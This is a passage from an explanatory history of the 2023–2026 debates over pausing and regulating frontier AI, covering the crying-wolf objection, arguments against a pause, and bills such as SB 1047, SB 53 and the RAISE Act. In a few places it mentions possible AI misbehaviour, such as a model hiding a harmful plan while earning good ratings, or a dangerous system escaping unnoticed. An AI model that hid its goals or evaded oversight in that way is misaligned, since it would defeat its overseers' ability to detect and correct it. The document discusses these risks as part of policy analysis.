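A commenter on Ó hÉigeartaigh's post doubted that the public would accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf. Even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, the commenter argued, AI would be doing impressive things in 2033, its importance would be obvious, and people would expect more. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that this was plausible or even likely, and called it a strong counterargument.

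Another commenter thought that impressive AI would have the opposite effect. People would benefit from it, see no large-scale harm, and conclude that "doomers" had tried to slow down something wonderful. If the public did turn against AI, it would probably be over jobs or misinformation. Governments might then restrict how companies sold AI while leaving them free to do the research that made it more dangerous.

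Both commenters expected AI to impress people, but they disagreed about what people would conclude. A more capable model makes it easier to believe that AI could one day overpower its makers. But if the model is released and nothing terrible happens, the last warning looks exaggerated.

By late 2024 the second reaction was common enough for the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose to describe a "crying wolf problem" among AI safety advocates. He said people were discounting the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. A forum writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had failed, and received none that qualified. The test was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of the writer's followers were sympathetic.

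Some proposals looked excessive in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, put models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations in a class that might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to stop work on such models, or even withdraw them, if they could not prove the models "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above the lower limit. Opponents can easily present a proposal for regulation as a prediction of disaster, even though it is not one.

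One commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that people still took campaigners against nuclear war and climate change seriously after decades in which the worst had not happened. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because anti-nuclear campaigners could point to Hiroshima and climate campaigners could point to rising temperatures.

### The cost of speaking early and the cost of waiting

Grace later defended early warnings in *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*. She argued that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, people should accept up to ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one attack. She thought people should score the records of those who give warnings instead of ridiculing anyone whose feared disaster did not happen.

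A reader replied that an attack and a wasted trip affect the shepherd and his neighbours differently. If an attack is only ten times as bad for the neighbours as a wasted trip, they will stop coming long before the shepherd thinks they should. Nobody will then respond to the next warning, even if there is a wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh had a similar fear, that a false alarm could waste effort and also make people ignore a true one.

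The choice he described can be written as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that dangerous AI arrives fast, *F* the harm from a false alarm if it arrives slowly, and *M* the harm from missing the policy window if it arrives fast. Campaigning now has the lower expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

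| Assumption | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Cost of a missed window (*M*) | Campaign now if the chance of fast AI is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the window is three times as bad | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Stating uncertainty halves the cost of a false alarm | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| A false alarm also ruins the later campaign | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Another window soon opens | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's belief that AI progress would probably be slow did not settle whether to campaign early. Someone who saw a 30 percent chance of fast progress should campaign under the first assumption but wait under the third. His advice to admit uncertainty mattered because campaigners who follow it have less to lose if progress is slow, and so have more reason to speak early, as the second row shows.

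### The forecast at the end of 2026

Nobody can yet say whether Ó hÉigeartaigh's estimate of more than ten years was right, since dangerous AI could still arrive before June 2033. But AI has moved much faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

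The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

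These results make a long wait less likely, but an AI can be skilled at mathematics without being able to overpower humanity. Todd also noted that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, as most forecasters had expected. In that respect, daily life in 2026 still resembled the slow world that Ó hÉigeartaigh had imagined.

His estimate was not unusually complacent for its time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

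Some of the shortest forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. At the lower rate, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected some further delay. Critics could therefore call the scenario a false alarm in January 2028 even if it turned out to be only a year or two early. The backlash that Ó hÉigeartaigh feared could happen whenever the danger arrives later than the date people remember, even if the delay is shorter than ten years.

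Events before 2026 had given his fear some support. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, and in 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *MIT Technology Review* interviewed prominent people who worry about AI's dangers for a series on correcting AI hype. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduced those interviews, called it "a weird time to be an AI doomer". But politicians can lose interest in a danger for many reasons, and none of this shows that failed predictions embarrassed them.

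In Britain the retreat did not last. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected" and might soon improve themselves without human direction. He promised to seek an international agreement on AI when Britain led the G20 in 2027.

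The transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), fits the forecast even less well. In it, the prime minister quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then credits Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister from a rival party, with founding the institute. Sunak was one of the leaders who took up the issue in 2023, and by late 2026 his early interest had earned him praise.

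A second policy window did open, so missing the first by waiting might have done less harm than campaigners feared. But the institute that advised Burnham existed because a government had acted during the first window. Burnham's immediate reasons were recent, including a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, so his speech does not show that the 2023 campaign persuaded him.

The public was also still paying attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Hubinger stated a probability, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended, but many people still treated his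 warning as a blunder or as marketing.

Opponents also kept citing failed predictions. A day after that report, Bolt (2026) used Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiology jobs to criticise "AI doomerism" in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on a conservative website. The forecast had nothing to do with extinction, but it damaged the credibility of someone who warned about both jobs and extinction. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, also repeated the old objection because he thought current AI was overrated. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he feared a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when truly general AI arrived.

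As of December 2026, the predicted loss of political support has not happened, at least in Britain, though 2028 is still more than a year away. Ó hÉigeartaigh specifically feared a backlash after years of slow and mostly harmless progress. That fear has not been tested, because AI progressed quickly.

### Whether an early pause would spoil a later one

Similarly, if AI companies paused before the danger was visible, people might decide that the pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included this possibility in a 2026 list of ways a pause could do harm. A supporter of a pause rejected most of the list but partly conceded this point, writing that with hindsight it might have been true of a pause in 2023 but seemed unlikely for one in 2026.

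A pause that prevents a disaster can look unnecessary afterwards. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the worry had been foolish. The six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 would have been even harder to defend. Companies went on to release models far more capable than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so opponents could have argued that the pause had achieved nothing.

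Mowshowitz, by contrast, had expected one pause to make the next easier. No leading company paused, so nobody knows which effect would have been larger. The history since 2023 shows only what followed an unsuccessful request for a pause. Opponents used the request to mock the campaigners, as Mowshowitz later complained, but a broader group still called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. A pause triggered by AI capabilities instead of a date would avoid some of the risk of stopping too soon.

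## The objection that hurried rules would do harm

Other objectors expected that if the campaign succeeded, legislators would hurriedly write rules that slowed safety research, shifted AI work to careless developers, or stayed in force long after people knew they were wrong. They made this case in forum posts and comments between March and September 2023, when there was very little legislation on frontier models to check it against. Campaigners and lawmakers have since written several bills, and some are now law.

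### Distrust of government

A LessWrong commenter, probably Ben Pace, who helped to run the site, liked much of the Future of Life Institute's March letter but refused to sign it, at first for two reasons. The pause was supposed to produce safety protocols that worked beyond reasonable doubt, and the commenter did not believe anyone could write them. If companies announced protocols anyway after six months, a signatory who objected would have to explain why they had signed. Another reader pointed out that the letter asked for *at least* six months, so a signatory could insist that the pause continue, and the commenter accepted this.

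The other reason was a distrust of government, which the commenter first called "vague and hard to pin down" but stated more firmly after a night's sleep. The commenter thought the letter's call for a government moratorium was an empty threat, since the institute could not make any government act, but worried more about what would happen if one did. The commenter expected the country's largest political factions to compete for the new power, which would end up with officials following procedures that none of them could change. After seeing how governments handled Covid, the commenter expected no better of them on AI. The commenter also thought that, as things stood, anyone worried about AI could at least argue with the people who made the decisions.

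The signatories also complained that unelected technology leaders were making choices for everyone. The commenter replied that competence mattered more than being elected, and thought probably no elected official understood neural networks or the case for extinction risk. Another reader answered that a few important people in the US government had taken a course on the subject.

Commenting on Stein-Perlman's Effective Altruism Forum post, JWS sympathised with this distrust but thought the LessWrong critics took it too far, perhaps because Americans trust government less than the British do. JWS thought the US government was one of the few actors able to coordinate the companies in the race, and did not see how saying nothing and leaving the government out could end well.

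Mowshowitz agreed that regulation usually stifles progress and rarely works as intended. He thought stifling progress might be useful against an existential risk, and that governments would create an AI regulator even if nobody in the safety community asked for one. He conceded that enforcing a lasting ban could require something close to a dystopia, but did not count this against the six-month pause, because companies would arrange it voluntarily. His reply did not address part of the objection, since the letter proposing the pause also called for governments to step in if the companies refused.

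Later events partly support each view. The British government hired people who understood the technology, and by 2026 its institute was warning the prime minister about loss of control. In the United States, Biden's reporting rule for large training runs lasted less than 15 months before a new president cancelled it. The rule failed because it was so easy to cancel, whereas the commenter had expected government to be clumsy and impossible to change.

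The commenter had offered to reconsider if someone wrote realistic stories of regulation going well, and four months later another forum writer published some stories in which it went badly.

### How a rule could raise the risk

In July 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post containing four short stories about regulation going wrong. Some of the stories contradict each other, and 1a3orn did not expect all of them to come true. But 1a3orn strongly expected more than one of the patterns in them to appear if heavy regulation passed.

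In the first story, Alice works on a company's safety team. She thinks a new model may have dangerous abilities that the standard tests have missed. The model is also slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, which breaks the regulator's equity rules. Congress wrote those rules before anyone invented the technique that worries Alice. Her manager agrees that the face recognition problem hardly matters, tells her not to put that in an email, and orders her to work on nothing else until the regulator approves the model.

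1a3orn compared this to institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects, and noted that there are almost as many theories of AI safety as people working on it. Even an honest and competent legislature that picks one theory may therefore direct safety teams to the wrong problem.

In the second story, two researchers want computing power for an interpretability experiment, a study of what happens inside a model. The regulator turns them down while it approves huge training runs for leading AI companies and military contractors. Those organisations have long relationships with the government, and the application form suits the kind of request they make. One of the researchers explains that the regulator was created by a coalition whose members had incompatible aims, so it has procedures but no coherent goal.

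To show that this happens in practice, 1a3orn cited America's main environmental review law, whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but leave out many similar renewable ones. Elmore later used the same kind of review as an example of paperwork that could helpfully delay AI. Her argument works only if the delay falls mostly on dangerous projects, but in 1a3orn's example it fell more heavily on the cleaner ones.

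In the third story, a hit film about an AI that kills everyone frightens the United States into closing its AI labs. Researchers move to India and Australia, which the United States cannot pressure because it needs them against China. Within one to four years the world has equally advanced AI, but in countries that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did in the meantime is useless because they did it on weak systems. 1a3orn did not think this exact future particularly likely. In the last story, which is closer to regulatory capture, a licensing law shuts down open models and enriches three large companies.

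One reader replied that aircraft manufacturing seems to have several of these problems to some degree, but guessed that flying is still safer with substantial regulation than without it. 1a3orn answered that people agree about what a safe flight is, while AI experts disagree about whether language models are harmless or will kill everyone. A law passed during that disagreement could lock in a view that everybody rejects two years later. 1a3orn also explained that the stories were meant to correct an imbalance. People in the community had read many stories about AI going wrong and almost none about AI policy going wrong, so they found the first kind of failure much easier to imagine.

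Another reader thought even flawed rules were worth having, because they would establish that AI was an unsafe industry in need of oversight. This reader admitted that such rules would do nothing if AI went from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, but defended them with a calculation. The reader assumed an 80 percent chance that AI develops slowly, and a gradual strategy that works half the time if it does and never if it doesn't. That strategy has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance of success, compared with 5 percent for a drastic strategy that is equally likely to work in either case. The opponent replied that a few months' delay would not save anyone, because nobody was close to solving alignment.

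The calculation assumes that flawed rules help. 1a3orn's stories are about rules that make things worse, so the reader's argument also depends on legislators noticing bad rules and repairing them. Aviation regulators could learn from crashes, but an AI regulator might not get useful warnings before a disaster too large to recover from.

### The effect of a pause on research and rivals

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the most detailed case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), published on 16 September during a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argued that campaigners had to show that the benefits of a moratorium would clearly outweigh its drawbacks. She thought a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

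Part of her argument was that alignment researchers make progress by trying a method on a model, seeing how the model misbehaves, and correcting the method. During a pause they could do this only with GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She said the field had been through one "pause" before, because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study until OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. They spent those years on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, which she thought had produced little of use and several misleading ideas. MIRI, the leader in this theoretical work, had since admitted that its efforts had failed.

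A commenter objected that the failure of earlier theory did not show that current methods worked. The commenter suspected that one of those methods, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, only taught it to play a nicer character. If so, the research that a pause would interrupt is less useful than Belrose thought. Her historical account also shows that researchers need capable models, but not that they need a constant supply of stronger ones.

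Belrose also argued that a pause would create an overhang of computing power that developers could use as soon as the pause ended. The amount of computing that a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If campaigners stopped the training of large models but chips kept improving at that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Belrose thought most of the danger from AI came from sudden jumps in capability, because people can use a well-tested AI to help check one that is slightly stronger, but not one that is far stronger.

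By the same formula, six months of hardware progress gives a factor of 2^(0.5/2.5), an increase of about 15 percent. Because this increase is so small, Mowshowitz could take overhang seriously in general and still dismiss it for the March letter. Belrose's argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause. Lifting such a pause gradually would help, but she doubted that governments would keep to a careful schedule. As countries outside the agreement caught up, participating countries would want to end the pause at once.

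She also distinguished the pause campaigners would choose from the one governments were likely to adopt. She thought a realistic pause would cover some Western countries and leave out others. The least cautious researchers would work for foreign labs, perhaps without leaving home. Illegal labs would rent computing power abroad. Legal ones would look for loopholes, such as building models that were smaller than the limit but just as capable. Safety researchers would need government approval for their experiments, and when to end the pause would become part of the culture war.

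Belrose's view of these costs depended on how dangerous she thought AI was. She called neural networks "white boxes" because their developers can read and change every number in them, which nobody can do with a brain. The standard training method adjusts all those numbers at each step to improve the model's performance. Belrose argued that this method would therefore almost certainly weaken any secret plan to kill people, since such a plan would not help the model earn good ratings. Many alignment researchers disagreed, because developers can see the numbers without knowing what they mean, and a model that hides a plan may earn the same ratings as an honest one.

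In the comments, Belrose estimated the existential risk from alignment failure at 1 to 2 percent. If governments managed to enforce a worldwide pause, she put the chance of tyranny at about 30 to 40 percent, because she thought enforcement would very probably need a powerful global authority. Let *a* be the chance of an AI catastrophe without a pause, *r* the fraction of that risk a pause would remove, and *t* the chance that enforcement leads to permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the pause is worthwhile only when *ar* is greater than *t*. With Belrose's numbers, *ar* is at most 0.02 and *t* is at least 0.3, so the harm is at least 15 times the benefit. Someone who put *a* and *r* at 50 percent and *t* at 5 percent would find the benefit five times the harm. People often disagreed about a pause because they disagreed about these estimates, for which they had very little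 evidence.

### Whether Belrose attacked a real proposal

David Manheim, a policy researcher who had written an essay for the same debate, replied the next day that Belrose's post contained "a giant straw man". She had assumed that some countries would impose a temporary pause and later lift it. Manheim said that nobody in the debate had proposed this, and that she had been able to read his essay a week earlier. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power, make clear that existing laws applied to AI, and commit to building an international system. They would immediately restrict the most dangerous models as a step towards a global moratorium, and would let developers build systems they had shown to be safe.

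Belrose answered that campaigners could not assume a measure would lead to a global agreement just because they called it a stop-gap. If the agreement never came, the world would be left with the partial pause she had described. She then added a note at the top of her post stating two independent objections, that a global pause was very unlikely to happen and that it would be harmful if it did.

Manheim was right about his own proposal, but the charge went too far. A temporary pause was a real proposal, since the March letter had called for a pause of at least six months and tens of thousands of people had signed it. The letter was addressed to every AI lab, so it did not call for a partial pause. But Belrose's point about a partial pause was a prediction of how governments would respond to the request, and Manheim could rebut it only by showing that the prediction was wrong.

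Manheim argued from history that treaties on nuclear weapons had mostly contained them without creating a world government. Treaties often achieve less than their supporters hope, but he could not think of many that had backfired. Gerald Monroe, another participant, replied that the great powers had accepted limits only after building enormous arsenals. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful technology with short-term profits or military uses that the world had effectively banned in the previous 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Industry found a more expensive substitute for CFCs, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious substitute.

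Monroe suggested registering large clusters of AI chips and recording who ran which model on them. He thought this would hardly slow the big companies and would make it much harder for a dangerous system to escape unnoticed. Manheim also wanted governments to monitor computing power as a first step, but he and Monroe disagreed about almost all of its purposes.

### Whether a pause would ever end

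Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm. But he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, through restrictions with no fixed end date. He thought this would probably do more harm than good, and that campaigners could make it more likely by asking for a pause without saying how it should end.

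Barnett sorted past moratoriums by how long they had lasted. Scientists began a voluntary halt to recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and soon ended it. The American government also lifted its 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous. By contrast, the bans on cloning humans and on making heritable changes to human genes show no sign of ending. He also counted the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as lasting, because a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963. That example is weaker than he suggested, because the moratorium had collapsed before the treaty existed, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed.

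He saw several ways AI could join the lasting group. A legislature could ban it openly. It could also extend a temporary measure, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month halt at some nuclear plants became part of a plan to close them all. Or a regulator could tighten its demands until nobody could meet them. Building nuclear plants remained legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity had hardly grown since 1990.

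Barnett thought AI was especially likely to follow this path, because nobody knew how to prove that a model was safe. If a law required proof, he doubted developers could supply it in six months, or even in decades. Overhang would add to the problem, because the longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump people would fear when it ended, and they might keep extending it. The halt to DNA experiments ended easily partly because scientists agreed on rules for containing the organisms, which gave laboratories a standard they could meet.

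Barnett also argued that a long ban would be hard to enforce. Countries had failed to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke a ban on AI would gain far more than a tax haven does. Enforcement would also get harder every year as computing got cheaper. The price of computation had halved every two to three years, so a ban that made chips 11 times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade. Barnett cited an estimate that better software halved the computing needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. If both trends continued, the cost of a given result would halve about every seven months, which would cancel the same price rise in about two years. That figure is pessimistic, because a ban would presumably also slow research on software. Barnett expected governments would eventually have to watch laboratories and individual researchers everywhere, and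 might need a global police state to do it.

Stein-Perlman replied that people and governments would give up a pause long before accepting totalitarian rule to maintain it. He also thought most of the benefit of campaigning came from measures short of an indefinite ban. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already lived in closed autocracies, and that it was odd to campaign for something harmful in the hope of getting something else.

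Manheim answered that it would be foolish not to build a stop button just because people might never need it. But he also said he wanted permanent restrictions on any system whose makers had not rigorously shown it to be safe. Barnett had therefore described at least one campaigner's aim correctly. His description fitted more campaigners by 2025, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on superintelligence with no end date.

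Barnett was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for releasing powerful systems, though he wanted to see the details first. His view on licensing was closer to that of many campaigners than to 1a3orn's.

Some people inside the companies later came to support building a stop button before deciding to use it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz reported on a letter from staff at leading labs. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Dean Ball, who had criticized the institute's 2025 statement and now worked for OpenAI. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to control the pace of AI development, and that it hoped to help the US government and others develop ways to do so.

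### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy, the community's lobbying group in Washington, gave the critics their first long text to examine. When the group introduced itself on LessWrong in the summer of 2023, some readers warned that it was about to create a powerful, opaque bureaucracy with little understanding, and that it had underestimated how many companies its proposals would affect. One of them complained that people who expected advanced AI soon and had extreme fears about it were using a broad community to push for laws that many of its members opposed, and were hiding the downsides.

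Another reader thought the objections were correct but doubted that they were the real reason for the dispute, because critics who thought extinction unlikely would oppose almost any strong regulator, however well designed. This reader agreed that a regulator would need a leader who really understood AI, and that such people would probably hate the job. But the reader thought that critics who wanted the safety community to do something else had to suggest something that would work.

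The Center for AI Policy published its bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024. According to the group's *Model Legislation* (2024), developers of advanced AI would need permits, the government would monitor specialised hardware, and people harmed by AI would find it easier to sue. A dedicated federal office would run the system and have emergency powers.

By then the group had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill, but it released the bill without a sponsor in Congress. A LessWrong writer respected the group's openness about what it wanted but feared that promoting a bill with no visible supporters would make the whole cause look bad. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, treated the bill as a chance to examine a "concrete actual model bill" instead of arguing about regulation in general. One reader of *RTFB* objected that the bill seemed to assume only America had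 real computers. The reader thought countries with fewer rules would soon have more advanced AI, while the bill dealt mainly with the danger that they might steal American models. Belrose had made much the same argument seven months earlier.

The emergency powers drew criticism from outside the community. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the group, replied to Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. He called the powers a backstop and pointed out that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. The time limit partly addresses the LessWrong commenter's fear of vague and lasting power, but two months is long enough to seriously damage a company by mistake, and a president might approve an extension for political reasons.

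In 2025 the Center for AI Policy released a second version, the Responsible AI Act. It kept permits, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers, but made a permit depend on an audit by an independent private firm. This reduced the expertise the government would need, which had been one of the critics' main concerns. It also created a risk that auditors competing for a developer's business would be reluctant to fail its models. Congress passed neither version, so it remains unknown whether a federal licensing office would have behaved like the one in 1a3orn's stories.

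### California's SB 1047

A more serious test came in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training one, a developer would have to either certify that it would lack certain hazardous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that could cause mass casualties, or adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. A developer who lied in a certification could be prosecuted for perjury. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the certifications and issue guidance.

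Scott Alexander was sceptical of California's AI bill at first because people on Twitter were saying it would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. After reading Mowshowitz's analysis, he concluded in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that it was "actually a pretty good bill" that its opponents had misrepresented. It applied only to models slightly larger than any that existed, or to models that matched them with less computing power, used more cleverly.

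The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thought the bill too weak. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) called it an important first step but wanted developers of frontier models to be strictly liable, which means they would pay for the harm their models cause even if they had been careful. Legislators would then not have to decide which precautions work, so they would avoid the mistake in 1a3orn's first story. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

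Wiener amended the bill repeatedly during the spring and summer:

- He added a cost threshold, so that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.
- He limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled, because a developer who has published a model cannot recall it.
- He protected people who adapt someone else's model, unless they spend at least $10 million on doing so.
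- In August he removed the perjury provision and the Frontier Model Division.
- Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, a familiar standard in American courts, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- The attorney general could generally seek penalties only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

Several of these changes answered objections that the forum writers had also made. Dropping the new division meant that no new agency could abuse vague powers, and the looser standard let developers change their methods as the science improved. But other groups appear to have prompted the changes. Open-source developers, universities and start-ups had pressed for the earlier amendments, and Anthropic had asked for most of the August amendments in a July 2024 letter. It argued that the state should punish companies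 whose carelessness led to a disaster, rather than dictate safety practices while the science was so young.

The drafting also shows that two of the objections from 2023 are hard to satisfy together. The LessWrong commenter feared officials with broad discretion, and 1a3orn feared fixed rules that nobody could update. A bill that gives officials less discretion usually has to put more detail in the statute, which then goes out of date. Wiener's amendments avoided this partly by leaving the details to companies and having courts judge them afterwards. That division of work is sensible for ordinary accidents, but a judgment after a catastrophe may come too late, which is why supporters had wanted the state to be able to act earlier.

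Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic said in August that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model for something risky. Like 1a3orn, he was objecting that the rule was badly aimed. But addressing his objections would have meant regulating more models, while the forum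 critics mostly wanted less regulation. Newsom was also under heavy pressure from the industry, so his stated reasons may not have been his only ones.

### The narrower laws in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend an approach. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and the reporting of dangerous incidents, partly because governments still knew little about what happened inside AI companies. The next month, Wiener added transparency requirements for frontier AI companies to another bill, SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

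New York went through a similar change in a few months. Alex Bores, a state legislator with a computer science degree, set out to revive some of the ideas in SB 1047, according to a January 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article stored by the Longterm Wiki. The legislature passed his Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June. That version barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. It would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

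Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version closely follows California's law, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed as an alternative to conflicting state rules. The act does not take effect until 2027, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

| Text | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | Certify before training that a model lacks hazardous abilities, or adopt safeguards | 10% of training cost, then 30% |
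| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Take reasonable care; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe; hire an outside auditor every year | The same, but mostly after harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe; publish safety plans; report incidents | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million |
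| RAISE Act as signed and amended, December 2025 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both states gave up the power to forbid a release. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) called what remains a disclosure-driven framework. Such laws do little of the harm that 1a3orn feared, because each company writes its own safety plan and can change it, but they may also do little good. One supporter of a ban on superintelligence called the requirement to publish a plan a minor win, since most leading companies already had one. The same supporter warned that requiring companies to follow their plans might encourage them to write plans that committed them to nothing.

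This supporter still favoured weak laws, because published tests and reports of incidents might alert people to a danger in time for stronger action. But legislators who have passed a weak law might think the problem is solved. A 1983 review of psychology experiments found mixed results on whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. Those experiments were about individuals, so they provide little evidence about legislatures.

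Some of the 2023 critics' reasoning reached the people who wrote these laws. The Californian experts and Anthropic both argued, as 1a3orn had, that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe safety methods. It is hard to tell whether that argument changed any votes, because the companies with the most to lose from strict rules made it too. Other critics went on to oppose even the narrower bills. A 2025 article for the Institute for Law & AI responded to Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein and Dean Ball, whom its writer considered among the most honest and incisive of these critics. The writer argued that their criticisms of particular bills were not exactly wrong but did not amount to a case against regulating.

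So far, events have gone against the prediction that a frightened legislature would rush through drastic rules. California took about 19 months to go from the first draft of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, and New York took about nine months over the RAISE Act. The bills became milder at almost every stage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described how OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, when safety was a priority for many governments, and how the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models.

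Lock-in remains possible, though of a kind the objectors did not emphasise. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explained that the plan would write these state rules into federal law and prevent the states from making their own. It would also strengthen the federal centre that tests AI models. If Congress adopted the plan, a state that found the rules too weak could no longer add to them, and campaigners would need another act of Congress to get stricter ones.

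## The proposal to commit to stopping later instead of pausing now

Some people who expected an immediate pause to do harm still wanted AI developers to be ready to stop. They proposed a conditional pause, in which a developer keeps working until tests show that a model has reached a stated level of danger, then stops until it has protections adequate for that danger. In the autumn of 2023 several influential members of the safety community came to support the idea, and AI companies soon wrote versions of it into their policies. Anthropic published the first such policy, but in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally.

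### The September 2023 pause debate

Belrose and Barnett had written their anti-pause essays for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted the debate, which was about the value of campaigning for a pause. Eleven people agreed to take part, including Manheim, Elmore, Stein-Perlman, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and two anonymous participants. The debate was to open on 16 September with essays on how a pause could work, what could go wrong and which policies might bring it about, followed by one essay a day.

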